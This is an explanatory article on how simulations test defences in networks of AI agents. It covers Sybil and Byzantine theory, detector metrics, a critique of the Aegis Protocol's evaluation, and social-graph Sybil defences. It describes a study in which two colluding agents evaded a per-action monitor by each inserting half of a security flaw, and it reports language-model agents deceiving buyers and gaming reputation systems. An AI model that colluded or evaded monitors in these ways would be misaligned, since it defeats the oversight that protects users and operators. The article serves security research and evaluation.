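# Simulating attacks on networks of AI agents: what the results can and cannot show

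## What is simulated when an agent network is attacked

An agent network is a group of AI agents, often with different owners, that exchange messages, work, payments or ratings. Each agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with a tool, looks at the outcome and repeats. Some agents may be hostile, and others may malfunction. A security mechanism is a rule, protocol or detector meant to keep the network working despite them. Examples include reputation scores, voting procedures and monitors that check each agent's actions before they take effect.

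Researchers test defenses against hostile agents mostly in simulation. They build a network, add hostile agents, and count how many the defense catches or how many it withstands before it fails. Because they added the hostile agents, they know for certain which ones are hostile, which is rarely possible in a working network. But they also decide what the hostile agents do, how the honest ones behave and what counts as success, and each of those decisions affects the result.

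### One market, three attacks

In a hypothetical marketplace, 100 agents each sell small jobs, such as translating a document or checking a set of accounts, and hire other agents for jobs they cannot do. After every job the buyer rates the seller, and agents choose whom to hire by average rating. Eighty agents are honest, meaning they follow the market's protocol, though they may make mistakes. The other twenty are hostile, so the attacker share is 20%.

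Suppose one person registered all twenty. They are then Sybil identities, which means that a single party secretly controls them. If that person has them hire one another and leave top ratings, a newcomer sees a seller that appears to have nineteen satisfied customers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) work through a case of this kind in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department. The reputation system in their example treats the number of endorsers as a sign of trust and cannot trace them to one source.

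Suppose instead that the twenty agents each have a different owner, and the owners have secretly agreed to praise each other's agents and give competitors bad ratings. This is collusion, secret cooperation between agents against the rules or interests of the rest. Every identity is genuine, so an identity check would not detect it. Reid and colleagues also count it as collusion when agents settle into a forbidden pattern by watching each other, without discussing a plan, or when they hide signals inside innocent-looking messages.

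A Byzantine agent is one that may behave in any way, whether because of a fault, such as corrupted memory, or because of malice. It might do good work for one buyer and bad work for the next, quote different prices to different partners, stop responding, or behave correctly for a month and then cheat.

Sybil attacks, collusion and Byzantine behaviour overlap. Sybil identities can collude without negotiating because they share an owner, and a cartel can use them to look like many independent sellers. "Byzantine" is the broadest term and covers both Sybil identities and colluders. The distinction still matters when choosing a defence, because proof that every agent has a separate owner would stop a Sybil attack but would not stop separate owners from forming a cartel.

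### Why one party can hold many identities

A network deals with identities and has no direct view of the parties behind them. In 2002 Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, set out what it would take to tell the parties apart. The setting was a friendly one for the defender: every message arrives within a known time, nobody can block anybody else, and everyone can use cryptography. If no trusted authority vouches for identities, the only direct evidence that two of them belong to two parties is that together they do something one party could not, such as solving two hard computational puzzles at once. Four short proofs show how little that evidence is worth:

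- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can present ρ identities. If the market's puzzle must be easy enough for an agent on a laptop, an owner with twenty laptops can hold twenty identities.
- If the market does not test all identities at the same moment, there is no limit. The attacker solves one puzzle, frees the machine and solves the next.
- If members accept any newcomer for whom *q* existing members vouch, then *q* hostile members can let in as many identities as they like.
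- If honest members do not coordinate the timing of their tests, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of *q* honest members and collect *q* vouchers for each. With 80 honest agents and four vouchers required, that makes twenty identities.

Resource tests therefore keep Sybil identities out only if all members have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone simultaneously, and the number of members who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number of hostile members. Douceur judged these conditions unrealistic for a large system. The remaining option is to rely on an authority, which may be hidden. For example, a network that tells its members apart by internet address depends on the organisations that hand out addresses. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013) points out that even then, an attacker who controls many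 hijacked computers has addresses in many places.

Some open networks can still be defended. If each identity must pass a test that takes resources, this may deter an attack that needs many fake identities, but attacks often need few. Mohaisen and Kim estimate that about 1% of users in a recommendation system vote on even a very popular item. Among 10,000 honest users that is 100 votes, which 101 fake identities can outvote.

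### Why agreement needs more than two-thirds of the agents

Some mechanisms are designed to bring the honest agents to the same decision, for instance on whether to expel a seller, without identifying the hostile ones. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this as a story about generals camped around a city, who can communicate only by messenger and some of whom are traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent.

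With three generals, one traitor is enough to make this impossible. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports receiving "retreat". Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was told to retreat has to retreat, so a treacherous commander can make two loyal lieutenants act differently.

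The result extends to larger groups. If 3*m* generals could cope with *m* traitors, then three generals could each play the parts of *m* of them and so cope with one traitor, which the previous step rules out. A group with *m* traitors therefore needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to guarantee agreement. A market of 100 agents can guarantee agreement with up to 33 Byzantine agents, but not with 34.

The bound holds for what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages. The sender fully controls their content, so an agent can misreport what another agent told it. Their solution for such messages assumes that every message sent arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message, which in practice requires time limits and synchronised clocks. The basic version also assumes that every agent can send messages directly to every other agent.

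If nobody can forge an honest agent's signature, two lieutenants can show each other the contradictory orders that the commander signed. Agreement is then possible with any number of traitors, provided that the honest agents can reach one another without going through a traitor. So a simulation in which honest agents reach agreement even though 40 of the 100 agents are traitors does not refute the theorem, because either the messages are signed or the traitors are not using the most damaging strategy.

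Honest agents can also agree on something false. The protocol ensures that they all work from the same input, even if that input is a buyer's invented complaint. The theorem's count of agents assumes that the sender of each message is known, and Sybil identities undermine that assumption. Douceur notes that a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/*g* of faulty parties when each can present *g* identities. In the market, a mechanism that withstands 30 hostile identities reaches its limit with three attackers who hold ten each.

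### The parts of a simulation

Neither proof shows how often a particular reputation formula or monitor fails against a particular attack. Finding out requires running it in a simulation. Any such simulation has honest agents, attackers, a network that determines who can deal with whom, the mechanism under test, a clock and a measure of the outcome.

*A Simulation Software for the Evaluation of Vulnerabilities in Reputation Management Systems* (Agate, De Paola and colleagues, 2021) models all of these mathematically. Each agent has a level of cooperativeness. In a file-sharing network, for example, a level of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 means that the agent satisfies 80% of requests on average. At every time step, agents deal with one another and pass opinions to their neighbours, and a formula combines each agent's own experience with the opinions it receives to compute reputations. Attackers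 can promote an accomplice, slander a victim, alternate between good and bad conduct, or take a new identity to escape a bad record. Among other measures, the software compares the resulting reputations with those that a central system would compute if it knew how every transaction had really gone.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a current framework for language-model agents, has much the same structure. It divides an experiment into six layers: setup (the agents, their links and what each can see of the others), scenario, attack, defence, execution (whose turn it is) and evaluation. A researcher can change one layer and keep the other five fixed.

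Hagag and colleagues' main finding was that a monitor that greatly reduced the success of a lone attacker made no difference when two agents colluded. In their simulation, several agents repaired faults in a shared body of code, and one of them had secret instructions to insert a security hole as well. The attack succeeded in 72% of runs without a defence and in 12% when a smaller language model checked every action. The researchers then gave two agents half of a flaw each. In one such pair, the first agent writes a function that opens files without checking the file path, and the second calls that function without checking the path either. Neither change is a hole by itself, and the monitor judged actions one at a time. The colluding pair succeeded in 30% of runs both with and without the monitor. Testing only the lone attacker would therefore have made the monitor look like a strong defence.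 Even against a lone attacker, it may be less effective than the 12% figure suggests, because the attacks followed fixed templates and did not adapt to it.

### Kinds of simulation and what they cost

In a rule-based simulation like that of Agate and colleagues, each agent follows a formula or a short program. Each step takes little computation, so a researcher can run large networks many times and vary every setting. However, the agents do only what their rules specify. If the rules make colluders always rate each other highly, a detector that looks for mutual high ratings will find them because of how the rules were written, whether or not it is a good detector.

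Language-model agents can act in ways that nobody scripted. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 such agents. Time advanced in steps of two simulated hours, the goods came from a public sample of eBay listings, and the platform's records of each item's owner and condition supplied the ground truth. Twenty of the agents ran on the model under test. When their instructions were to exploit other traders, 33.4% of the deals they made as sellers were for an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than stated. Under ordinary instructions, which told them to be truthful, the figure was 15.4%. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) also describes agents that exploited weaknesses in a reputation system without instructions to do so.

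Experiments with language-model agents are expensive. The agents in *BazaarBench* made 357,608 calls to language models, and Wang and colleagues put the cost of having another model judge the transcripts at about $6,487, not including the agents' own calls. One way to save money is to mix language-model agents with rule-based ones. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market where a simple rule-based agent can trade alongside language-model agents because they all use the same interface.

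A trace-driven simulation adds simulated attackers to records of real activity, such as a year of ratings from a working market. The honest behaviour is real, and the main difficulty is getting the records. But the people or agents in the records cannot react to attackers who were not there, and any real attackers among them are counted as honest. *BazaarBench* took only the goods from eBay and had models generate the behaviour, so it is not trace-driven.

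A replica runs real software in a sealed copy of its surroundings. The agents in *ORBIT* edit real open-source code and operate browsers and desktops inside isolated containers without public internet access. A run of 50 coding tasks with a monitor took Hagag and colleagues two and a half hours of machine time and cost them $40.76, nearly all of it for model calls. A single comparison is cheap at that price, but the total rises quickly when every attack is tested against every defence in every arrangement of agents. The whole project cost about $7,974.

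Experiments on live networks are rare, partly because an attack would put other people's money and data at risk. The agents also belong to different owners, and no organisation can test on its own a system that others partly run. Reid and colleagues call this a "joint evaluation gap". There was also little to test in mid-2026, when the companies they consulted had many agents but seldom connected them deliberately. Basic facts about a live network are hard to verify too. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

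A simulated market can be restarted from a saved point, but a live one can't. Wang and colleagues saved three simulated markets at day 30 and restarted copies of them 45 times, so that the same twenty agents faced the same history under each model and each set of instructions. The nearest live counterpart in their comparison is Project Deal, in which the AI company Anthropic had agents trade real goods for a week, with no adversarial runs. Wang and colleagues say that their figures are not estimates of fraud on a real platform.

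### Four numbers from one table

Suppose that a detector in the market of 100 gives every agent a suspicion score, and that the scores fall into three bands.

| Suspicion score | Hostile agents | Honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 2 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 |
| Low | 4 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

If the market flags every agent with a high or medium score, it flags 24 agents, 16 of them hostile. The detection rate, or recall, is the fraction of hostile agents flagged, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of honest agents flagged, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the fraction of flagged agents that are hostile, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The remaining third are honest, and the same detector would have lower precision if attackers made up a smaller share of the market.

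All three numbers depend on how high a score must be before the market flags it. If it flags only the high scores, the detection rate drops to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 2.5%, while precision rises to 83%.

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the detector scores a random hostile agent as more suspicious than a random honest one, with ties counting half. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The hostile agent has the higher score in 1,212 of them and the two tie in 344, so the AUC is (1,212 + 172) / 1,600, or about 0.87. Guessing would give 0.5. Because the AUC does not depend on a threshold, it does not show how many honest sellers would lose their business once somebody chooses one.

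The monitor that cut the lone saboteur's success to 12% in *ORBIT* also wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. Hagag and colleagues eliminated those false alarms by raising the threshold, but the saboteur's success then went back up to 30%.

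## Deciding what a simulation is meant to show

Before the first run, the researcher should write down the claim the simulation will test. "The reputation system is robust against fake sellers" is too vague, because it leaves open how many fake sellers there are, what they may do and how much damage counts as failure. For the market of 100 agents, a testable version would be: "If one owner controls up to 20 identities that give top ratings only to each other, none of them is among the ten highest-rated sellers after 30 days." A single fake seller in the top ten on day 30 would refute it. According to *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017), if it is hard to name evidence that would refute a claim, that is a sign that the claim is imprecise or rests on hidden assumptions.

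Statisticians have a checklist for this step, which they use when testing their methods on artificial data. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) lists aims, data-generating mechanisms, methods, estimands (the quantities a method tries to estimate) and performance measures. In an agent network, the data-generating mechanism is the code that determines how honest and hostile agents behave, and the estimand might be which agents are hostile. The checklist does not explicitly include the factors that change from run to run, such as the share of agents that are hostile, but *Tidy simulation* (2025) adds them.

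Writing the claim down first also limits later adjustments. A researcher who tries three attacks, four network sizes and five thresholds has 60 combinations to choose from, and a new mechanism will probably beat an old one in some of them. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns that undisclosed choices of this kind can make any method look superior, and recommends registering the plan in advance. The researcher can still explore other combinations, but readers can tell which comparisons were planned.

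### Five kinds of claim

Simulation is most useful for finding failures. A single run can show that a mechanism fails, even under atypical conditions, as long as the attack stays within the assumptions of the claim being tested. *Using simulation studies* even suggests testing a method under unrealistically extreme conditions to find out where it breaks. In *ORBIT*, two colluding agents, each with half of a security flaw, exposed a weakness in judging actions one at a time. That result does not depend on how often real agents collude.

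A simulation can also compare two designs under equal conditions, with the same market, attackers and random numbers. These conditions can still favour one design. Suppose one detector looks for agents that praise each other and another looks for agents that run on the same machine. The first detector wins if the simulated attackers praise each other from separate machines, and the second wins if they share a machine and spread their ratings widely. The comparison is informative only for markets where attackers behave as simulated, so a careful study includes both attacks.

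To locate a threshold, the researcher raises the share of attackers until the mechanism fails. Apart from chance variation, this simulated threshold is an upper bound on what the mechanism can withstand across all attacks, and the true limit may be much lower. For example, a voting rule that withstands 30 hostile agents in a simulation and fails at 31 is not necessarily safe against 30, because a cleverer attack might defeat it with 20.

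Other claims concern effects that appear only when many agents interact. In the economist Thomas Schelling's simulated neighbourhoods, residents who wanted only about 30% of their neighbours to be like themselves still ended up segregated. This refuted the assumption that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice, but it did not show what had caused segregation in any actual city. Similarly, a simulated agent market might show that a rating rule is enough to send most jobs to a few early sellers, but the same pattern in a real market could have a different cause.

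Estimating a real-world rate is the hardest task, because the answer depends directly on inputs that the researcher often has to guess. Suppose hostile sellers cheat on half their jobs and get as many jobs as anyone else. The fraud rate is then half of whatever share of hostile sellers the researcher chooses, so a share of 20% makes one job in ten fraudulent, and a share of 2% makes one in a hundred fraudulent.

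### Why one failure outweighs many successes

Suppose a protocol is meant to keep the honest agents in agreement with up to 33 Byzantine agents out of 100, whatever the Byzantine agents do. One run with 20 Byzantine agents is enough to refute this claim if two honest agents reach different decisions. If the honest agents all agree, the run only shows that the protocol withstood the particular behaviour it tested. No simulation can test every behaviour, because if each of the 20 Byzantine agents can send "yes" or "no" to each of the 80 honest agents, a single round of messages allows 2^1600 combinations, a number with 482 digits.

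The failure has to occur under the stated assumptions. A run with 40 traitors would be irrelevant to this claim, as would one in which an attacker had stolen a key that the protocol assumes to be secret. The researcher should also replay the run to rule out a bug in the simulator. A single miss does not refute a claim about averages, such as "the detector flags 80% of hostile agents".

The same asymmetry holds for security in general. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that people can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, because the harm may still come later. A system that has passed every test is "simply not proven insecure", in the words of *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025).

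Herley argues that no observation can refute a claim that a defence is necessary. To refute "an agent network without identity checks is insecure", somebody would have to find a network that lacks the checks and will never come to harm. Observing new attacks can therefore justify adding defences but never removing them. A simulation can partly avoid this problem by defining success over a fixed period. If the goal is "no fraudulent sale in 30 days", a run that meets it without identity checks refutes the claim that this goal requires them. The goal may not capture all the harm that matters, however.

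The usual way to cover attacks that nobody has tried is a mathematical proof. *MAGIQ* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, includes a proof that its protocol for finding other agents is as secure as an idealised version. The proof covers even strategies that nobody has thought of, but it assumes that the provider on the other side of the exchange is honest and that attackers decide which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts. Herley and van Oorschot consider such a guarantee valuable because it concentrates doubt on the assumptions. Those still need checking against the real system. According to *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024), each counterexample found in that system can help make the formal model more realistic.

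### Results that are true by construction

A result is true by construction if it follows from how the researcher wrote the simulation, regardless of how well the simulated mechanism works in reality. For example, a programmer might represent a signature check with one line of code that rejects any message whose sender is an attacker. Every forgery would then fail, even if the real signature scheme were weak or its software had a bug.

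In a sense every output of a simulation follows from its code, so the definition needs to be more precise. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that agreement between data and a claim is bad evidence if the method was "practically guaranteed" to find it and had little chance of exposing flaws. For a security simulation, the test is whether a worse mechanism would have produced a worse result. It would not have with the one-line signature check, but it probably would have in *ORBIT*, because the monitor was a working language model that read each action, and a model worse at spotting attacks could have let more through.

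The way a simulation is built can also guarantee that attacks succeed. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) tested attacks on two protocols that agents use to exchange messages. For CORAL, it used the project's own server software and ran nine kinds of attack in each of 50 trials. For ACP, it used a simulation that deliberately checked digital signatures only in part, because many deployments treat such protections as optional. An attack that succeeds because of a missing check shows a risk in those deployments, but it isn't evidence that ACP's design is weaker than CORAL's.

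A control run can help detect the problem, but switching the defence off is not enough. Code that makes attacks fail whenever the defence is on and succeed whenever it is off would pass that control without testing anything. A better control replaces the defence with a flawed version, such as a signature checker that accepts an old signature on a new message. If the simulated attackers never exploit the flaw, their failure against the sound version is little evidence that it works.

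### Twenty thousand failed attacks on the Aegis Protocol

*The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) proposes a security framework for networks of AI agents and reports that none of 20,000 simulated attacks on it succeeded. The framework has three layers. Each agent has a digital identity that it can create without a central registrar, signs its messages with a method meant to resist quantum computers, and supplies a zero-knowledge proof before it acts. The proof shows that the action complies with a policy without revealing the agent's private data. In one example, agents and data each have a level from 1 to 4, and an agent must prove that its level is at least as high as the data's.

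The simulation modelled up to 1,000 agents that analyse cybersecurity threats. Attackers tried 10,000 times to impersonate another agent, and agents tried 10,000 times to violate a policy, but every attempt failed. The other main result was that generating a proof took a median of 2.79 seconds.

Adapala and Alugubelly tried to build real cryptographic software into the simulation, but it would not compile reliably. Instead, they drew the time for each proof at random from a log-normal distribution with parameters μ = 1.025 and σ = 0.145, which they had set to match published benchmarks. This distribution has a median of e^μ, or 2.79 seconds, and a standard deviation of 0.41 seconds. They report the same two figures from the simulation's logs, so their result for proof time follows by construction from the parameters they chose.

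The attack results are harder to classify. Adapala and Alugubelly name the script that ran the simulation but do not explain how it determines whether an attack succeeds. The simulation contained neither the library they had tried for the signatures nor Halo2, the system meant to generate and check the proofs, so the zeros are not evidence that this software resists forgery. The attackers were also non-adaptive, meaning they never changed their strategy in response to what the protocol did.

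To test the stability of the results, Adapala and Alugubelly varied the proof times by 20% in each direction. Attack success stayed at 0%, as expected, because a slower proof is no easier to forge. A relevant test would have varied something that could let an attacker in, such as the number of stolen keys or the share of messages that agents fail to check. The timing results are also puzzling. The median moved only to 2.71 and 2.88 seconds, whereas changing μ by 20% would have moved it to about 2.27 and 3.42, and changing σ would not have moved it at all.

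Adapala and Alugubelly's two simulated attacks don't cover much of the danger that their paper describes. Their threat model includes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads. A hijacked agent can sign harmful messages with its own key, so the attacker doesn't need to forge anything. Their table of threats lists "None" as the protection against collusion and Byzantine faults, and they leave both to separate governance layers. Two colluding agents could each prove that their own action complies with the policy and still do harm together. Letting agents create their own identities also doesn't prevent one owner from creating twenty identities.

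The design has another weakness that these trials could not have revealed, however many were run. The security of Halo2 proofs depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, and a large quantum computer could compute them. An attacker with such a machine might be able to forge the proofs but not the signatures.

### How much zero out of 20,000 rules out

A count of zero does not mean that the probability is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this when some were reporting operations without any complications. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

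For 20,000 attempts, this gives 0.015%, or about one success in 6,700. It gives 0.03% for impersonation and policy violation separately, with 10,000 attempts each. Even the lower figure would allow 150 successes a day in a network that faced a million attempts a day.

The limit accounts only for sampling error, the risk that a longer run of the same simulation would have produced a success. It does not account for the risk that the simulation is wrong. If the code makes every forgery fail, running 20 million attempts would lower the limit to 0.000015%, but we would learn nothing more about Aegis.

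Someone who wants to know what fraction of all kinds of attack would succeed has a sample of only two, because 10,000 attempts of one kind are not 10,000 independent samples of what attackers might do. The approximation 3/*n* doesn't work for such a small sample, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives an upper limit of 78%. Even that limit assumes that the researchers picked the two kinds at random, and a real attacker would look for the kind that works.

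### The case for an early model

Adapala and Alugubelly acknowledge several of these limits. They call their evaluation early-stage, write that only real implementations can fully validate the protocol, and plan to add the missing software, adaptive attackers and formal proofs. They still conclude that their analysis and simulation show that the protocol is effective against critical threats. An argument in their appendix, which uses no simulation, supports that conclusion better. They argue there that anyone who could forge a proof of compliance could also solve a mathematical problem that experts consider intractable. The argument is only a sketch, and it assumes that the designers have correctly translated each policy into the form the proof system checks.

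A model without real cryptography can still be useful, because building it makes the designers specify what each agent sends, checks and waits for. It can also reveal delays before anyone has written the full system. At 2.79 seconds per proof, an agent that must prove every action before taking it can manage at most about 1,290 actions an hour. A simulation could show how much this slows a chain of agents that wait for one another, or how many valid requests an attacker would need to overload the network. Adapala and Alugubelly list this kind of overload as an open risk. The proof time would still be an assumption, but the delays would also depend on how the agents interact, so the simulation could show that the design is too slow.

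### Naming a result that would have counted against the mechanism

One way to judge a simulation is to name an outcome that would have counted against the mechanism and ask whether the simulation could have produced it. For Aegis, the obvious outcome is an agent accepting a forged message. The paper gives no reason to think this could have happened in the simulation, so its absence is weak evidence for the mechanism.

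A small change would make the policy test more demanding. The proof system uses whole numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. If a level-1 agent asks for level-4 data, the difference 1 − 4 becomes a huge positive number unless the policy's code restricts the range. Adapala and Alugubelly mention such overflow errors among the remaining risks. A simulation that ran the real proof software could test one policy with this restriction and one without it. If level-1 agents obtained level-4 data only under the faulty policy, we would know that the test can detect this error, and their failure under the correct policy would be evidence that it blocks such requests.

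## Simulating Sybil identities

To simulate a Sybil attack, a researcher has to decide:

- what the attacker pays to create an identity, keep it active and replace it after a ban
- how many identities the attacker creates
- which honest agents those identities connect to, and how they connect to one another
- how they behave, including how well they work, whom they hire and how they rate others
- what the mechanism can see of all this, and whose reports it relies on

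Evidence is most plentiful on how Sybils connect to other accounts. From 2006 onwards, computer scientists designed defences meant to detect Sybils from the pattern of connections on a social network. They tested these defences mostly on simulated Sybils. Two large social networks, Renren in China and Tuenti in Spain, later supplied data on real ones.

### Cost and number

Many simulations fix the number of Sybils and leave out the cost of creating them. In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012) added 5,000 Sybils to networks of about 7,000 to 19,000 users. They chose a large number to stress each defence. On a network of 10,000 users, a third of all accounts were then fake. According to *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015), Facebook estimated in 2014 that at most 1.2% of its monthly users were fake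 accounts that broke its rules. Inspecting accounts at random would therefore find fakes far more often in the simulation than at Facebook's estimated rate.

The effect of adding more Sybils depends on the mechanism. If a market averages all ratings, each extra Sybil adds a vote, but if the mechanism caps the total influence of all Sybils behind the same few connections, adding a thousand more may not increase their influence. The researcher can test this by raising the number of Sybils until the mechanism fails or the result stops changing.

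The cost of a Sybil identity has several parts. Getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated sign-ups, cost a fraction of a cent when Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013) wrote *SoK*, a survey of Sybil defences. Connections cost more, but Boshmaf and colleagues cite a price of $26 or less for linking fake accounts to 1,000 users. In an agent market, the attacker also has to pay for language model calls if an identity does real jobs, but an identity that only rates other agents costs almost nothing to run. A simulation that doesn't model the attacker's budget should still state which of these costs it sets to zero.

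### How random walks find Sybils

An attacker can create any number of Sybils and link them to one another. A link between a Sybil and an honest user, called an attack edge, is harder to get because the honest user has to agree to it. If few honest users agree, the few attack edges form a bottleneck between the Sybils and the honest users. SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), both by Yu and co-authors, use random walks to exploit this bottleneck. A random walk starts at one user and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen friend of the current user.

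The method works if the honest part of the network is fast mixing, which means that a random walk of order log *n* steps, in a network of *n* users, ends on a practically random link. Mohaisen and Kim report that designers assumed 10 to 15 steps would be enough for a million users. A walk that short seldom leaves the honest part, because it would have to cross one of the few attack edges.

In SybilGuard, each user sends out one long walk, and every user along it records the sender's cryptographic key. A member accepts a newcomer if their walks cross and the user at the crossing confirms having the newcomer's key. SybilLimit replaces the long walk with many short ones and records the key only at the last link of each.

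Suppose a network has a million users and 10 million friendships. In SybilLimit, the number of walks each user sends out is close to the square root of the number of friendships, so about 3,160 here. If each walk picks a friendship at random, two honest users have a 63% chance of picking at least one in common. If both send twice as many walks, the chance rises to 98%.

A Sybil's walks end among other Sybils unless they cross an attack edge. With 14-step walks, SybilLimit's routing rules let the attacker use one attack edge to record keys on at most 14 × 3,160 honest links, or about 44,000 of the 10 million. The 3,160 links an honest member has picked will include about 14 of those, and the attacker can use each to get one Sybil accepted. This gives the bound of order log *n* accepted Sybils per attack edge. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, though the exact constant depends on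 the design.

The corresponding bound for SybilGuard is of order √*n* log *n*, or about 13,800 Sybils per attack edge. An attacker with 50 attack edges could get about 690 Sybils past SybilLimit and 690,000 past SybilGuard, however many identities the attacker created. If we again ignore constants, SybilGuard's guarantee holds only up to about 72 attack edges, and SybilLimit's up to about 72,000.

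If an attacker has 10,000 Sybils and 50 attack edges, SybilLimit keeps out at least 9,300 of the Sybils. At about 725 attack edges, or one for every fourteen Sybils, the theorem still holds but no longer guarantees that any Sybil is kept out. With 10,000 attack edges, one for each Sybil, the bound allows 138,000 acceptances, nearly fourteen times the number of Sybils. A simulation that puts thousands of Sybils behind a few dozen attack edges therefore tests the defence only where the theorem already guarantees that most Sybils are kept out.

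### Tests of the two assumptions

In 2010 Mohaisen and co-authors measured how fast real social networks mix and found that many mix more slowly than the defences assume. When mixing is slow, short random walks from honest users in outlying communities fail to meet the walks of other honest users, so the defence rejects the outlying users as Sybils.

The SybilLimit paper dealt with this by removing every user with fewer than five links, and repeating this until everyone left had at least five. The remaining network mixes faster, but it can be much smaller. When Alvisi and colleagues did this to a network of Wikipedia editors, it shrank from 92,117 people to 13,069. SybilLimit in effect treats the other 86% as Sybils, but a test that starts from the trimmed network doesn't count them as false alarms. In an agent market, the same step would remove newcomers and specialists with few customers.

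Also in 2010, Viswanath and co-authors compared several of these defences and found that they all in effect rank users by how well connected they are to a trusted user. A general-purpose algorithm for finding communities did about as well. The comparison also showed that the defences share a weakness. Honest users form communities that have few links to each other, so an attacker who knows these communities can make a group of Sybils look like another honest community.

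The other assumption is that attack edges are scarce. Alvisi and colleagues tested it by copying a network of 63,392 Facebook users, treating the copies as Sybils, and having them send about 817,000 friend requests to the originals. The attacker had one attack edge for every eight Sybils if honest users accepted 1% of the requests, and more than one per Sybil if they accepted 10%. SybilLimit, which ran on a trimmed version of this network, was very accurate at 1% but became much less accurate as the acceptance rate rose.

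Where the attack edges go can matter more than how many there are. In a standard simulated attack, Alvisi and colleagues turned randomly chosen Facebook users into Sybils until there were 50,000 attack edges, which would take roughly 2,000 users. They then added new Sybils to bring the total to 10,000. The community-finding algorithm from the 2010 comparison separated the Sybils from honest users almost perfectly. But Alvisi and colleagues designed another attack that defeats the same algorithm with only two attack edges. Both edges connect one honest user to a chain of Sybils, each linked to the next two. The algorithm builds a trusted group by repeatedly adding whichever neighbour leaves the group with the fewest outside links for its size. Once the algorithm reaches the chain, it keeps adding Sybils until it has accepted them all.

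### Renren: Sybils without Sybil friends

In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied fake accounts, or Sybils, on Renren, a social network that then had 120 million users. Their detector had led Renren to ban more than 100,000 Sybils in about six months, and the company supplied data on 560,000 more that it had caught by other means. About 80% of the Sybils had no Sybil friends, so most did not belong to tight Sybil communities.

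The rest formed 7,094 separate groups, each with more attack edges than links between its own members. The largest contained 63,541 Sybils, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million attack edges, or 155 per Sybil. A bound of log *n* accepted Sybils per attack edge does not guarantee that any Sybil in such a group is rejected.

Most of the links between Sybils also seem to have been accidental. An attacker who wanted fake accounts to look established would link them to one another first and approach strangers afterwards. In a sample of 1,000 Sybils from the largest group, links to other Sybils appeared at almost random points in each account's history. Yang and colleagues attribute this to software that attackers used to find popular users and send them friend requests. The software sometimes targets Sybils that have become popular, and Sybils accept nearly every request they receive.

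Attack edges were not scarce either. Honest users accepted 26% of the requests that Sybils sent, so an attack edge cost about four requests.

The way Yang and colleagues found their Sybils could have affected this result. One sign their detector used was that an account's friends did not know one another, so it would tend to miss tight groups of Sybils. This can't explain the whole finding, because the other 560,000 accounts were caught by methods such as spam filters and user complaints, which do not select for isolated accounts. But Sybils that nobody caught might still have behaved differently.

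Alvisi and colleagues then simulated the Renren pattern on their Facebook network, with separate Sybils that each had many attack edges. They measured the AUC of five defences.

| Defence | AUC against Renren-style Sybils |
|---|---|
| GateKeeper | 0.49 |
| SybilLimit | 0.45 |
| SybilGuard | 0.44 |
| Alvisi and colleagues' preferred algorithm | 0.37 |
| Community-finding algorithm | 0.34 |

All five algorithms scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing, so they tended to trust the Sybils more than the honest users. This is probably because a Sybil with many honest friends is better connected than an ordinary person. The last two algorithms in the table had been almost perfect against the standard attack on the same network. They did worse here because the simulated Sybils connected differently.

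### Tuenti: clusters that a random walk could find

Graph structure did help at Tuenti, where Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank. The method starts from a set of users whom staff have checked and gives each an equal amount of "trust". At every step, each user passes its trust on in equal parts to its friends. This stops after about log *n* steps, before much trust has crossed the attack edges. SybilRank then divides each user's trust by their number of friends and ranks users by the result, with the lowest at the bottom. To avoid penalising outlying communities, it starts with checked users in each major community, which at Tuenti meant manually checking about 100 people.

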